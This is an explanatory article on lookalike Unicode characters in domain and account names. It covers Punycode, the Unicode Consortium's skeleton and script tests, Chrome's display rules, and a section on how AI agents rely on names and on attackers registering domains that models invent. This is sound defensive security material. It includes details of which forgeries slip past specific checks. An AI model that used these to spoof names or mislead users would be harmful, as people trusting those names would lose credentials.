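# Lookalike letters from other scripts and how AI agents judge trusted names

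## Letters that look alike and names that carry trust

The name "paypal" consists of six Latin letters. If someone replaces the first a with the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430), the result, "pаypal", looks the same in most fonts. Software treats the two as different strings because it compares their code points in order. A code point is the number that Unicode, the standard modern software uses for text, gives each character.

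| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a person sees | p | a | y | p | a | l |
| All Latin | U+0070 | U+0061 | U+0079 | U+0070 | U+0061 | U+006C |
| One Cyrillic letter | U+0070 | U+0430 | U+0079 | U+0070 | U+0061 | U+006C |

The comparison fails at the second letter, where the code points are 97 and 1072 in decimal (the digits after "U+" are hexadecimal). Characters that look alike in this way are called homoglyphs. They matter most in identifiers, which are strings that each identify one thing in a system, such as the names of domains, software packages and user accounts. People recognise an identifier by its shape, but the system looks it up by its code points, so whoever registers the second string owns a name that looks like PayPal's. Increasingly, the reader of the name is an agent, a language model that acts through tools, for example by opening pages, installing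 software or filling in forms.

Normalisation, a routine text clean-up step in many programs, does not remove the problem. It converts different encodings of equivalent text to one standard form, so that an é stored as one code point matches an e followed by a separate accent. But Cyrillic а is a separate letter, not another encoding of Latin a. The developer paultendo points out in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing* that normalisation leaves the altered "pаypal" (U+0430) unchanged.

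### Why the same shape has several code points

The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter on the standard's design, separates characters from glyphs. A character is a unit of written language that carries meaning, and a glyph is the shape a font draws for it. Unicode numbers the characters but leaves their shapes to font makers, whose designs differ. The upright Cyrillic letter п (U+043F) does not look much like a Latin n (U+006E), but its customary italic form in Russia does. Serbia customarily uses a different italic form. Whether two characters are homoglyphs therefore depends partly on the font, so no list of homoglyphs can be final.

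Characters belong to scripts, the sets of letters that people use together in writing. The Unicode Consortium gives letters in different scripts different code points even when they have the same look, sound and meaning, so there is a Latin o (U+006F), a Greek ο (U+03BF) and a Cyrillic о (U+043E). Languages that use the same script share code points for the letters they have in common, so English and Vietnamese share one Latin a, and Russian and Bulgarian share one Cyrillic а (U+0430).

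Unicode gives letters from different scripts separate numbers even when they look the same. The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* explains why with the example of Latin B (U+0042) and Greek Β (U+0392), whose lowercase forms are b and β (U+03B2). If the two capitals shared a code, a program could not change a word to lowercase without first working out which script it was in. Whistler (2023), in a technical note on the decision, adds a historical reason. Older character sets for Greek and Russian computers already held a full local alphabet beside the Latin one, and a standard that merged the alphabets could not have exchanged text with them reliably. One mobile-phone character set did merge the Greek capitals with their Latin lookalikes, which left it with no Greek lowercase, and the idea never spread. Unicode does encode Chinese characters only once, because Japanese, Korean and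 Chinese readers have long regarded them as one shared script.

The arrangement is also permanent, since the standard forbids reassigning a character once it has a code point. Any defence has to be applied when people register, display or judge names.

Cyrillic is the usual source of substitutes because many of its lowercase letters match Latin ones. The letters а (U+0430), с (U+0441), е (U+0435), о (U+043E), р (U+0440), х (U+0445) and у (U+0443) pass for a, c, e, o, p, x and y. Greek has few lowercase matches beyond ο (U+03BF) for o and, in some fonts, ν (U+03BD) for v. Armenian has օ (U+0585), ո (U+0578) and ս (U+057D), which resemble o, n and u. Many more Greek capitals match Latin ones, but domain names are in lowercase, so the capitals are more useful for forging the display name on a message.

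### How the domain name system stores other scripts

The domain name system turns names into network addresses. In practice, it accepts only letters, digits and hyphens from ASCII, the basic English character set. An internationalised domain name (IDN) contains characters outside that set. To look one up, software lowercases and normalises each part between the dots, rewrites it in an ASCII form called Punycode, and puts "xn--" in front. The German word "bücher" becomes "xn--bcher-kva".

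*Punycode* (Costello, 2003) defines a reversible encoding that gives each Unicode string exactly one ASCII form. To encode the altered "pаypal", in which U+0430 replaces the first "a", the encoder copies the ASCII letters in order, which gives "pypal", and adds a hyphen. It then expresses the instruction to insert U+0430 after the first letter as a single number.

The number counts steps. A decoder starts at code point 128, the lowest one outside ASCII, and tries every slot in the string before moving up to the next code point. "Pypal" has six slots: one at each end and four between the letters. To reach Cyrillic а, at 1072, and then the slot after the first p, the decoder takes

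(1072 − 128) × 6 + 1 = 5665 steps.

The encoder writes 5665 with the smallest place first, using the letters a to z for 0 to 25 and the digits 0 to 9 for 26 to 35. The places here are worth 1, 35 and 1225, so "4ve" means 30 + 21 × 35 + 4 × 1225 = 5665. The stored name is xn--pypal-4ve. If the forger had replaced the other a, the stored name would be xn--paypl-7ve.

In this form the deception fails, since nobody would take xn--pypal-4ve for PayPal. But the xn-- prefix means only that a name contains non-ASCII characters. Russia's Cyrillic country domain, рф (U+0440, U+0444), is stored as xn--p1ai, and Punycode makes honest names as unreadable as dishonest ones. Costello warns that the encoded strings also bring back old ambiguities, such as O with 0 and I with l and 1, without any context to help the reader resolve them. Browsers therefore have to decide which form to show for each name.

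### The demonstration of 2001

Gabrilovich and Gontmakher, two doctoral students at the Technion in Israel, described the attack in 2001, while the standards for IDNs were still under discussion. Their paper, *The Homograph Attack*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2002 and begins with a real fraud. In April 2000 an anonymous web page in the style of the Bloomberg news service reported a false takeover of PairGain, whose shares jumped 31 percent before falling back. The link to the page showed a numerical address, but many readers believed the story anyway. A registered domain name that spelled "bloomberg" with a Cyrillic о (U+043E) or е (U+0435) would have removed even that clue.

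They also imagined a lookalike of a bank's name that led to a relay, which would pass all traffic to the real bank and record the passwords. The customer would see a working bank site, and anyone who bookmarked the false address might keep using it for years.

To show that the first step was possible, they registered a version of microsoft.com with Cyrillic с (U+0441) and о (U+043E). According to Gabrilovich's page, *The Homograph Attack*, they bought it legally from an ordinary registrar, Register.com. Most browsers then needed an extra program to open such a name, and some displayed it in an ASCII form older than Punycode, beginning "bq--". The experiment showed that a registrar would sell the name, but it did not test whether anyone would be fooled by it. It became easier to believe that people would be fooled in February 2005, when a demonstration at the ShmooCon hacker conference used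 "pаypal" with Cyrillic а (U+0430), and browsers that supported IDNs opened a different site under what looked like PayPal's address.

Gabrilovich and Gontmakher proposed several defences that have held up well. A registry could forbid names that mix alphabets, though they thought this would block useful names such as "CNNenEspañol". Unicode classes ñ as a Latin letter, so a rule about scripts would allow that name. A browser could colour the unusual letters, or only those that share a word with letters of another alphabet. The browser could also keep a map of letters that look identical and check each requested name against similar ones already registered. The Unicode Consortium later standardised roughly this approach.

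### Other names that deceive

Homoglyphs from another script are one trick among several, and the others call for different tests.

| Kind of name | Example | Difference from the trusted name |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph substitution | "pаypal" with U+0430 | One code point, invisible in most fonts |
| Typing error | "payapl" | Two letters have changed places |
| Added words | "paypal-login" | The trusted name is intact, with a word attached |
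| Same-script lookalike | "rnicrosoft", with r (U+0072) and n (U+006E) for m (U+006D); "paypa1", with the digit 1 (U+0031) for l (U+006C) | Visible on close reading, and all ASCII |
| Name a model invents | An "admin" page on a domain that the brand never owned | No genuine name to compare it with |

A misspelled name relies on a typing mistake. Nobody types a Cyrillic letter into an English word by accident, so a homoglyph has to reach its victim in a link or in text to copy. Same-script lookalikes need no IDN and pass any test for mixed scripts. By the time the two students bought their domain, other people had already registered "micr0s0ft", with zeros (U+0030) for the letter o. A well-known fraud against PayPal used a capital I (U+0049) for the final l. The owner had registered "paypai", which could be written with a capital I because the domain name system ignores case.

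Adding words to a trusted name is probably the most important of these methods in practice. The Unicode Consortium calls the danger from lookalike characters "often overstated" and says that most phishing, the theft of credentials through false sites and messages, relies on social engineering or on plainly misleading names such as "secure-wellsfargo". It gives no figure, but if it is even roughly right, a perfect detector of Cyrillic letters would miss most phishing.

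The newest kind is the invented name. A language model asked for a web address sometimes produces a plausible one that has never existed, and an attacker can register it. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this phantom squatting. It gave two small, inexpensive models 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million distinct addresses, of which 37 percent led nowhere. That rate is a poor guide to everyday use because many of the prompts were worded as if a page existed, for example by asking for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace. The headline count of about 250,000 domains free for an attacker to take is also hard to reconcile with the group's own breakdown, in which only about 87,630 of the dead addresses had an unregistered root domain. The rest were made-up pages or subdomains of domains that somebody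 already owned.

The individual cases are more persuasive. On March 8, 2026, both models produced addresses on the same unregistered domain, which resembled that postal marketplace, even at the lowest randomness setting. Somebody registered the domain 23 days later, on March 31, and put up a phishing site. Unit 42 infers that the attacker, who had built the site with an AI coding assistant, arrived at the name the same way its own models did. The evidence shows only that the name was predictable, since the logs Unit 42 describes concern how the site was built. In another case, an attacker had registered a false domain for a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before the models produced it, which suggests that people and models tend to produce the same plausible names. The kinds also overlap, since one of the predicted domains was a betting company's name followed by "-login".

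### Where an agent relies on a name

At several points in its work, an agent may act on a name before it has any other evidence.

- When it chooses a search result, it picks one address from a list by title, summary and domain, without having seen the page.
- When it follows a link, it may go by the visible text, which need not match the address underneath.
- When it installs a package, it passes a name to a registry and receives whatever code the owner of that name has uploaded.
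- When it calls a tool, it selects from a menu by name and description, and hands over data with the call.
- When it accepts an instruction, it may do so because the message bears the name of its user, a colleague or a trusted service.

Unit 42 argues that such a mistake does more harm when an agent makes it. A person who lands on a phishing page still has to type a password or open a file, whereas an agent may fetch a page and act on its contents in one run, with no human decision in between. Unit 42 bases this argument on how agents work, as the phishing sites in its case studies targeted people. However, an agent that reads a page as text may have an advantage, because its input distinguishes the Latin "a" (U+0061) from the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430), while a screen does not show the difference. Experiments would have to establish whether models use this difference.

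### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

A detector is any rule, program or model that separates genuine names from impostors. A false positive is a legitimate name or text that it flags as an impostor, and a false negative is an impostor that it misses. A rule that flags every Cyrillic letter would catch "pаypal", which contains the Cyrillic letter U+0430, but it would also flag any Russian newspaper's Cyrillic domain. A rule that flags only mixed scripts would allow the newspaper's domain but flag an Arabic phrase containing the Latin letters "RSS", a mixture that the Unicode Consortium describes as quite common in ordinary text. No rule about scripts would catch "paypal-login", because all its letters are Latin.

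Because impostors are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 names in a million are impostors, and that a detector catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. People soon start clicking past such warnings. An agent that obeys them will refuse to open the sites of many honest Russian, Greek and Japanese businesses, but if it learns to ignore them, it will eventually give a password to an impostor.

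## The Unicode Consortium's test for lookalike names

Unicode Technical Standard 39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, is the Unicode Consortium's published method for finding lookalike names. Version 17 (Davis and Suignard, 2025) sets out two tests, the first of which compares two names to see whether they look the same, while the second checks whether the letters in a single name belong together. Version 18 (Hadley and Pournader, 2026), which replaced it in August 2026, left the first test unchanged and made one change to the second, which matters mainly for Chinese.

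### Comparing two names by shape

The comparison turns each string into an internal string called a skeleton. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical, so the comparison does not measure how similar the strings look. A program builds a skeleton in four steps.

1. Decompose the string into base letters and separate marks, such as the accent on é (U+00E9). This form of normalisation has the name NFD.
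2. Drop the characters that normally have no visible shape, such as the zero-width space (U+200B) and the soft hyphen (U+00AD).
3. Replace each character with its prototype, the character or short sequence that represents its shape in the standard's data file, confusables.txt. A character without an entry stays as it is.
4. Decompose again, because a prototype can bring in marks that are not in the standard order.

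Here is the procedure for PayPal's name and two forgeries of it.

| | Genuine name | One Cyrillic letter | Cyrillic letter and zero-width space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | p a y p a l | p U+0430 y p a l | p U+0430 y U+200B p a l |
| 1. Decompose | p a y p a l | p U+0430 y p a l | p U+0430 y U+200B p a l |
| 2. Drop ignorable characters | p a y p a l | p U+0430 y p a l | p U+0430 y p a l |
| 3. Substitute prototypes | p a y p a l | p a y p a l | p a y p a l |
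| 4. Decompose again | p a y p a l | p a y p a l | p a y p a l |

The three names all differ, but their skeletons are the same. Only step 3 changes the forgery with one Cyrillic letter, replacing Cyrillic а (U+0430) with Latin a (U+0061) as the data file specifies. The forgery with the zero-width space also needs step 2. A program that follows all four steps catches the zero-width space. In a table of defences, paultendo lists it as something the lookalike data fail to catch, which is true of a program that only looks characters up in the file.

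A prototype can be longer than the character it replaces. The data map œ (U+0153) to "oe" and m (U+006D) to "rn". The skeleton of "microsoft" is therefore "rnicrosoft", which matches the all-ASCII forgery that begins with r (U+0072) and n (U+006E). paultendo's threat model treats this pair as absent from the data, which seems to be a mistake. *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, also by paultendo, surveys detection systems and describes Ergo, a chat server whose developers removed the mapping for m to reduce false positives.

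The file cannot record that two sequences look alike when their individual characters do not. For example, the Tamil word "shri" can begin with ஶ (U+0BB6) or ஸ (U+0BB8), which are normally easy to tell apart. Some common platforms display the two spellings identically, but the comparison does not detect the resemblance.

The result can depend on whether a program lowercases a name before or after computing its skeleton. The data map both the digit 1 (U+0031) and capital I (U+0049) to l (U+006C), so "paypa1" and "paypaI" both match "paypal". But the domain name system ignores case, and if a program first lowercases "paypaI" to "paypai", the name no longer matches, because lowercase i has a different prototype. According to paultendo, the data map the digit 0 (U+0030) to capital O (U+004F), so "micr0s0ft" matches "microsoft" only if the program lowercases the skeletons before comparing them.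 Ergo's developers chose to compute the skeleton first and lowercase it afterwards, because lowercasing first discards information about how a name looks.

A computer stores Hebrew and Arabic letters in reading order, but the screen shows them from right to left. For names with these letters, the program first puts the characters in the order in which they will appear. Davis and Suignard give a pair of strings, one starting with Latin A (U+0041) and the other with Greek Α (U+0391), that are confusable in a left-to-right paragraph but plainly different in a right-to-left one.

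The test compares two names, so it can flag "pаypal" (U+0430) only if somebody has put "paypal" on a list of names to protect, or if a registry checks each new name against those it already holds. A match also doesn't show which of the two names is the impostor.

### Which scripts a name belongs to

The script test needs no list. Unicode's data give every character a set of scripts that use it. For most letters the set has one member, while digits, hyphens and other shared characters count as belonging to every script. The resolved script set of a string is the intersection of these sets over all its characters:

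R(x₁x₂…xₙ) = A(x₁) ∩ A(x₂) ∩ … ∩ A(xₙ)

Here A(x) is the set of scripts for the character x, and R contains the scripts that are in the set of every character in the string. If R is empty, the string is mixed-script. In "pаypal", the set for p contains only Latin and the set for а (U+0430) contains only Cyrillic, so R is empty.

A plain intersection would also reject a lot of ordinary Japanese, which combines Chinese characters (the Han script) with two sets of syllable signs, hiragana and katakana. To prevent this, the standard adds entries for whole writing systems to the sets before intersecting them. Every Han, hiragana and katakana character also gets the entry "Japanese". Han characters and Korean letters get "Korean", and Han characters and Bopomofo, a phonetic script used in Taiwan, get "Han with Bopomofo".

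The string ねガ shows the effect. The first sign, ね (U+306D), is hiragana, and the second, ガ (U+30AC), is katakana, so without the extra entries the intersection would be empty. With them it is

{Hiragana, Japanese} ∩ {Katakana, Japanese} = {Japanese}

and the string passes. The word 〆切, "deadline", passes more easily. Its first character, 〆 (U+3006), occurs in Han, hiragana and katakana text, and its second, 切 (U+5207), is Han, so the two share Han as well as every writing system that includes Han.

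Hadley and Pournader added one more writing system in version 18, traditional Chinese with Latin, and every Latin letter and Han character now belongs to it. As a result, the Chinese word for karaoke, 卡拉OK, which was a mixed-script string under version 17, is now a single-script string. The change also lets a forger pass the script test by writing the last letter of "paypal" as the Chinese stroke 丨 (U+4E28), though the wide spacing of Chinese characters would make this a poor forgery in most fonts.

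The standard's examples are spellings of the word "Circle". The last column of the table applies when the genuine word is on the list of protected names.

| Spelling | Characters that are not plain Latin letters | Resolved script set (version 18) | Script test | Skeleton comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | None | Latin; Chinese with Latin | Passes | Genuine name |
| СігсӀе | U+0421, U+0456, U+0433, U+0441, U+04C0, U+0435 | Cyrillic | Passes | Caught |
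| Сirсlе | U+0421, U+0441, U+0435 | Empty | Caught | Caught |
| Circ1e | U+0031 | Latin; Chinese with Latin | Passes | Caught |
| C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | U+1D5C2, U+1D5CB, U+1D5BC, U+1D5C5, U+1D5BE | Latin; Chinese with Latin | Passes | Caught |
| 𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | U+1D5A2, U+1D5C2, U+1D5CB, U+1D5BC, U+1D5C5, U+1D5BE | All scripts | Passes | Caught |

The script test catches one forgery in five. It is useful mainly because it works on names that nobody has thought to protect. The mathematical letters, which Unicode provides for formulas and counts as belonging to every script, also fail a simpler check. The standard's recommended list of characters to allow in identifiers leaves out obsolete letters, invisible characters and styled variants like these. Another check looks for digits from more than one number system, since the Bengali digit four, ৪ (U+09EA), looks like an 8 (U+0038).

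### Six levels of strictness

Even with the extra writing systems, the script test rejects some everyday names. The Japanese word for "T-shirt" is Tシャツ, a Latin T followed by three katakana signs (U+30B7, U+30E3, U+30C4), and these have no script or writing system in common. The standard therefore sorts strings into six restriction levels. Each level accepts everything the stricter levels accept, and each application chooses the loosest level it will allow.

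| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | ASCII characters | circle |
| 2. Single Script | Any string with a non-empty resolved script set | ねガ |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Latin with Japanese, with Korean, or with Han and Bopomofo | Tシャツ |
| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other script in widespread use, except Cyrillic and Greek | An Arabic name containing "RSS" |
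| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of allowed characters | Toys-Я-Us, with Я (U+042F) |
| 6. Unrestricted | Everything else | Circle in mathematical letters |

Latin with Japanese is thus allowed from level 3, and Latin with Cyrillic or Greek only from level 5. Davis and Suignard do not explain why, though they remark that the data include "a large number of mappings between Latin and Cyrillic text". The rule probably reflects how often legitimate names mix the scripts and how easily their letters can be confused. Japanese writers routinely put Latin letters in their names, so a strict rule would produce many false positives, and few kana could pass for a Latin letter in the middle of a word. Cyrillic has convincing substitutes for many Latin letters, and legitimate names that mix the two alphabets within a word are mostly logos and jokes.

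Playful names such as "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE", with Greek λ (U+03BB), are at level 5, the same level as attacks such as "pаypal" with Cyrillic а (U+0430). An application that accepts names only up to level 4 rejects all three.

Level 4 (Moderately Restrictive) also allows some lookalikes, because its exception covers only Cyrillic and Greek. Armenian is in widespread use and has its own lookalikes. "Micrօsoft" with an Armenian օ (U+0585) qualifies because it combines Latin with one other recommended script.

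### Words spelled wholly in another script

The string "ѕсоре" looks like the English word "scope" but consists of five Cyrillic letters (U+0455, U+0441, U+043E, U+0440, U+0435). It is a whole-script confusable, and it passes the script test at level 2 because all its letters come from one script.

The Unicode Consortium's standard defines a way to check whether a name has a lookalike in another script, without using a list of protected names. The test takes every string that is confusable with the name and removes those that share a script with it. If any remaining string is written in a single script, the name has a lookalike in another script.

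Many legitimate names have a lookalike in another script. The Russian word сор (U+0441, U+043E, U+0440), which means "litter", looks exactly like the English word "cop". The procedure flags both, though neither is an attempt to imitate the other. Davis and Suignard warn that it is likely to flag a large number of legitimate strings in Latin and Cyrillic.

The Unicode Consortium used to supply a data file for this test but withdrew it with version 9 of the standard. According to the Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms*, it did so because the test's result depends on which characters an application supports. For example, nobody could register the Cyrillic "ѕсоре" on a site that accepts only the Russian alphabet, because ѕ (U+0455) is a Macedonian letter that Russian doesn't use. The English word "scope" therefore has no Cyrillic lookalike on that site.

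Davis and Suignard's remedy is to check which scripts the doubles use and then consider where the name appears. Their example is the Latin word "circle" and its Cyrillic double "сігсӀе" (U+0441, U+0456, U+0433, U+0441, U+04C0, U+0435). Each has a double in the other's script, so the bare test flags both. But a reader would expect the Latin word under .com and the Cyrillic string under Russia's .рф (U+0440, U+0444). A browser can therefore warn only when the Cyrillic string appears under .com or the Latin word appears under .рф.

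This removes many of the false positives, but not all. Many honest businesses register a name in their own script under .com, and Davis and Suignard acknowledge that a name and its ending can legitimately differ in script. For example, a Russian waste company that registered сор (U+0441, U+043E, U+0440) under .com would still get a warning.

The standard also suggests an optional language check, which requires at least one language's alphabet to contain every letter in the name. This would probably stop "сігсӀе", because і (U+0456) is used in Ukrainian and Ӏ (U+04C0) in languages of the Caucasus. But it would not stop "ѕсоре" (U+0455, U+0441, U+043E, U+0440, U+0435), since Macedonian uses all five letters.

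### Transitivity, fonts and changing data

Because every character has exactly one prototype, if A looks like B and B looks like C, the test treats A and C as lookalikes whether or not anyone would mistake one for the other. The result is sometimes reasonable. For example, the test links the Coptic letter ⲥ (U+2CA5) to Latin c (U+0063) through the Greek letter ϲ (U+03F2), and all three do look alike.

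At other times the test is too inclusive. The data treat the Turkish dotless ı (U+0131) and the ordinary i (U+0069) as the same shape because the two letters look identical when an accent is placed on them. The Turkish words "adı" ("its name") and "adi" ("ordinary") are therefore confusable, although Turkish readers easily tell them apart. Davis and Suignard considered measuring how close two characters are, which would avoid this problem, but decided against it because it would need much more computation and better data.

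To collect the data, Erik van der Poel, and later Davis, ran programs over large collections of fonts to find characters with identical glyphs. Volunteers at several companies, including native speakers of languages with different scripts, also contributed lists. The editors dropped a pair only if the two characters were always distinct at common sizes, both within a font and between fonts. A pair that is identical in one widely used font and easy to tell apart in the rest can therefore stay in, and the test does not account for which font the reader has. For applications that need fewer false positives, the Consortium also supplies a narrower file of pairs that a type designer would probably draw identically in any typeface.

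Honest mistakes can also count as evidence that two characters look alike. Contributors to the Consortium's database of local conventions sometimes typed a danda, the upright stroke that ends a sentence in Hindi, where the file format required a vertical bar. *UTC #186 properties feedback & recommendations* (Scherer and Hadley, 2026) records that the working group responded by listing the danda । (U+0964) and 13 similar marks from other scripts as lookalikes of the bar | (U+007C). Because the lookalike relation is transitive, all these characters are now lookalikes of one another.

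The same document describes entries in the file that had no effect. Roozbeh Pournader wrote a script to find entries for characters that step 1 of the procedure always breaks up, so they never reach the lookup in step 3. One such entry paired Ȧ (U+0226) with Å (U+00C5). The full procedure reduces both to an A with a mark and does not treat the dot and the ring as lookalikes, so the two letters are not confusable. A program that looked up the raw characters would have treated them as confusable. Removing these entries changed no result of the official test. The developer of libu8ident, a library that checks identifiers in source code, calls the data "extremely buggy", with at least seven exceptions needed for ASCII and 12 for Greek.

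Other revisions do change results, so a pair of names that is safe under one version may be confusable under the next. Constable (2026), in *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback*, announced "significant revisions" to the lookalike data for version 18. Most of the additions that Scherer and Hadley list are from South and Southeast Asian scripts, which the standard identifies as needing more attention. One is the Lao vowel ແ (U+0EC1), which looks like two copies of another vowel, ເ (U+0EC0). The file will change again, since the Unicode Consortium asked in a later action item for more pairs of Chinese characters, including 言 (U+8A00) and 訁 (U+8A01).

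### Why a skeleton is not a cleaned-up name

Davis and Suignard strongly warn against repairing names by converting whatever a user types to its skeleton and storing the result. This would turn "pаypal" (with U+0430) into "paypal", but it would also turn the genuine "microsoft" into the forgery "rnicrosoft" and the Russian сор (U+0441, U+043E, U+0440) into the English "cop". Many skeletons mix several scripts, and some are not valid identifiers.

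A program may keep skeletons in an index to check a new name quickly against millions of old ones. It uses them only for comparison, and nobody reads them. The program must recompute them all whenever it moves to a new version of Unicode, because two versions can give the same name different skeletons.

According to paultendo, attackers in 2013 registered names on the music service Spotify in raised capitals, such as ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ (beginning U+1D2E, U+1D35). Spotify's clean-up step, which was not a skeleton, converted this to "BIGBIRD" the first time it ran and to "bigbird" the second time. A password reset requested for the attacker's account therefore went through to the account of the real bigbird. A safe conversion gives the same result however often a program applies it. Skeletons are supposed to have this property too, but before version 7 of the data some did not.

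The proper way to normalise names for storage is NFKC. It goes further than NFD by replacing stylistic variants with plain characters, including fullwidth letters, ligatures and the mathematical letters in "C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾" (U+1D5C2, U+1D5CB, U+1D5BC, U+1D5C5, U+1D5BE). NFKC maps characters by meaning, while the lookalike data in confusables.txt map them by shape, so the results sometimes differ. paultendo compared the two using the Unicode 16 data in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The clearest conflict is over the long s, ſ (U+017F), used in eighteenth-century printing, which NFKC turns into s (U+0073) and confusables.txt turns into f (U+0066).

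Suppose someone registers "ſteve", spelled with U+017F, on a site that already has a user called "steve". If the site applies NFKC first, it gets "steve" and detects the collision. If it only computes the skeleton, it gets "fteve", which matches no existing user. Each conversion is correct for its own purpose. paultendo initially described the lookalike entries as wrong but later withdrew that criticism.

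The other 30 conflicts, which involve 16 styled versions of capital I, seven of zero and seven of one, are less serious. NFKC turns the mathematical bold 𝐈 (U+1D408) into a plain I (U+0049), which the lookalike data then map to l. The data also map 𝐈 directly to l, so the skeleton is the same with or without NFKC. The same is true of the zeros and ones. The capital I's cause trouble only if a program lowercases them between NFKC and the lookalike mapping. Otherwise, the long s is the only one of the 31 characters whose skeleton depends on whether a program applies NFKC first.

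None of the systems in paultendo's survey applies NFKC in its lookalike lookup. Chrome's skeletons start from NFD, as the standard requires, and the Rust compiler's warnings start from the related form NFC. This hardly matters for domain names, because software normalises them before looking them up, which removes any long s. A site that lets people choose usernames should make two separate checks, one on the NFKC form and one on the skeleton of what the user typed. The standard has no rule for combining them. paultendo sent the findings to the Unicode Consortium, which filed them under miscellaneous feedback, and NFKC still does not appear in the version 18 procedure.

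## Lookalike web addresses in Chrome, 2017 to 2026

A browser has to show every internationalised domain name either in its own letters or in Punycode. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox mostly showed Punycode if a name mixed alphabets and the letters themselves if it used only one. In April 2017 Xudong Zheng published a web address that used only one alphabet and looked exactly like apple.com.

### An all-Cyrillic apple.com

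Zheng (2017), in *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, compared two forgeries of Apple's name, both under .com.

| Forgery | Code points | Stored form | What Chrome showed at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "аpple" | U+0430, then Latin p, p, l, e | xn--pple-43d | Punycode |
| "аррӏе" | U+0430, U+0440, U+0440, U+04CF, U+0435 | xn--80ak6aa92e | The letters |

The script rule caught "аpple" with a Cyrillic а (U+0430) because it mixes scripts, but missed the name that Zheng bought, which is entirely Cyrillic. The fourth letter of that name, ӏ (U+04CF), is used in languages of the Caucasus. Even the optional language check in the Unicode standard would allow the name, because Chechen uses every letter in it.

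Zheng attributed the perfect resemblance to the font in Chrome's and Firefox's address bars. Safari was not vulnerable. Internet Explorer showed the Cyrillic letters only on computers set up for a language that uses them, so a Russian user could see the false "apple" while an American user would see Punycode.

The padlock in the address bar did not help users spot lookalikes either. Wordfence, a security company, obtained a free certificate for its own lookalike domain, and Chrome and Firefox both displayed the padlock, according to iTnews' *Unicode flaw in Chrome and Firefox aids phishing*. Such a certificate confirms only that a site controls the name in its address, regardless of what the name looks like.

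Zheng had reported the problem to both browser makers on January 20. Chrome's developers finished a fix on March 24 and released it with Chrome 58. Mozilla declined to change Firefox. In a passage that Zheng quotes, Mozilla argued that whole-script lookalikes "can't be detected programmatically" and that its earlier method, a list of trustworthy domain endings, had become unworkable as new endings multiplied. It considered the registries responsible for preventing lookalikes. Where a registry such as the one for .com did not prevent them, Mozilla said, owners of well-known names would have to find the lookalikes and register them first.

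Mozilla was right that no program can tell from the letters alone whether сор (U+0441, U+043E, U+0440) is a Russian word or a forged English one. Chrome's developers got round this by treating the domain's ending as evidence. According to the magazine CIO, the first version of the fix would show Punycode if every letter was a Cyrillic lookalike of a Latin one and the ending was an ordinary Latin one such as .com or .de. Chrome still displayed the false "apple" in Cyrillic letters under Russia's Cyrillic ending. It also did so under the Chinese, Greek and Korean endings, which made less sense.

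Relying on registries to block lookalike names has had some success. The Register's *It has been 15 years, and we're still reporting homograph attacks* (2020) reports that in 2020 researchers at the company Soluble worked with Verisign, which runs .com, to stop people registering such names. By then, more than a dozen lookalike sites were online. Mozilla's bug tracker still has an open request, *IDN spoofing*, for Firefox to compare names with those of popular sites, as Chrome does. A commenter there notes that Firefox showed Zheng's domain in its original letters while Chrome and Edge showed it in Punycode.

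It is less clear how much harm the technique was doing. Two weeks after Zheng's post, the Universal Acceptance Steering Group, which campaigns for software to accept domain names in every script, said that phishing with lookalike IDNs was rare (UASG, 2017). The group has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it agrees with the Unicode Consortium that plainly misleading names cause most of the harm.

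### Chrome's rules, in order

Google publishes the current rules with Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge. *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* lists 13 steps, which the browser applies separately to each label, the part of a name between two dots. The first step converts the stored form to Unicode. The browser then shows the label in its own letters if it passes all the remaining steps, and otherwise in Punycode.

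| Step | A label fails if it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cannot be converted properly, for example because it starts with a combining accent | Keeps out malformed names |
| 3 | Has a character that the Unicode standard does not recommend for identifiers | Keeps out obsolete letters, symbols and styled letters |
| 4 | Has a character on Chrome's own disallowed list | Covers characters that the standard allows but Chrome's developers do not |
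| 5 | Mixes scripts beyond a few permitted combinations | Catches "аpple" with Cyrillic U+0430 |
| 6 | Mixes digits from two number systems | Stops the Bengali four, ৪ (U+09EA), from passing for an 8 among ordinary digits |
| 7 | Has invisible characters, such as the same accent twice in a row | Stops two different names from looking identical |
| 8 | Has a character outside its usual setting, such as the Catalan middle dot · (U+00B7) anywhere but between two l's | Stops rare marks from passing for punctuation |
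| 9 | Is a mixed-script confusable under the Unicode standard | Gives a second check on mixtures |
| 10 | Consists only of lookalike letters from one script, under an ending that does not suit that script | Catches Zheng's domain |
| 11 | Has only digits and characters that look like digits | Protects names made of numbers |
| 12 | Matches a pattern that Chrome's developers consider dangerous | Covers characters that deceive only in certain positions |
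| 13 | Has the same skeleton as a popular domain once its accents are gone | Catches "googlé", with é (U+00E9), under .com |

Since version 51, Chrome has ignored the user's language settings when displaying web addresses, so a name looks the same in Moscow as in Chicago. Its documentation describes the general aim as a compromise, because many of Chrome's billions of users read addresses in other alphabets, and showing them Punycode or warnings too often would make the web harder to use.

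Step 5 uses the standard's "Highly Restrictive" level, which allows Latin to mix only with Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and Chrome allows only the basic Latin letters in those mixes. This is stricter than the level that allowed "micrօsoft" with an Armenian օ (U+0585), but it also means that Chrome shows some legitimate names in Punycode, such as an Arabic name containing "RSS".

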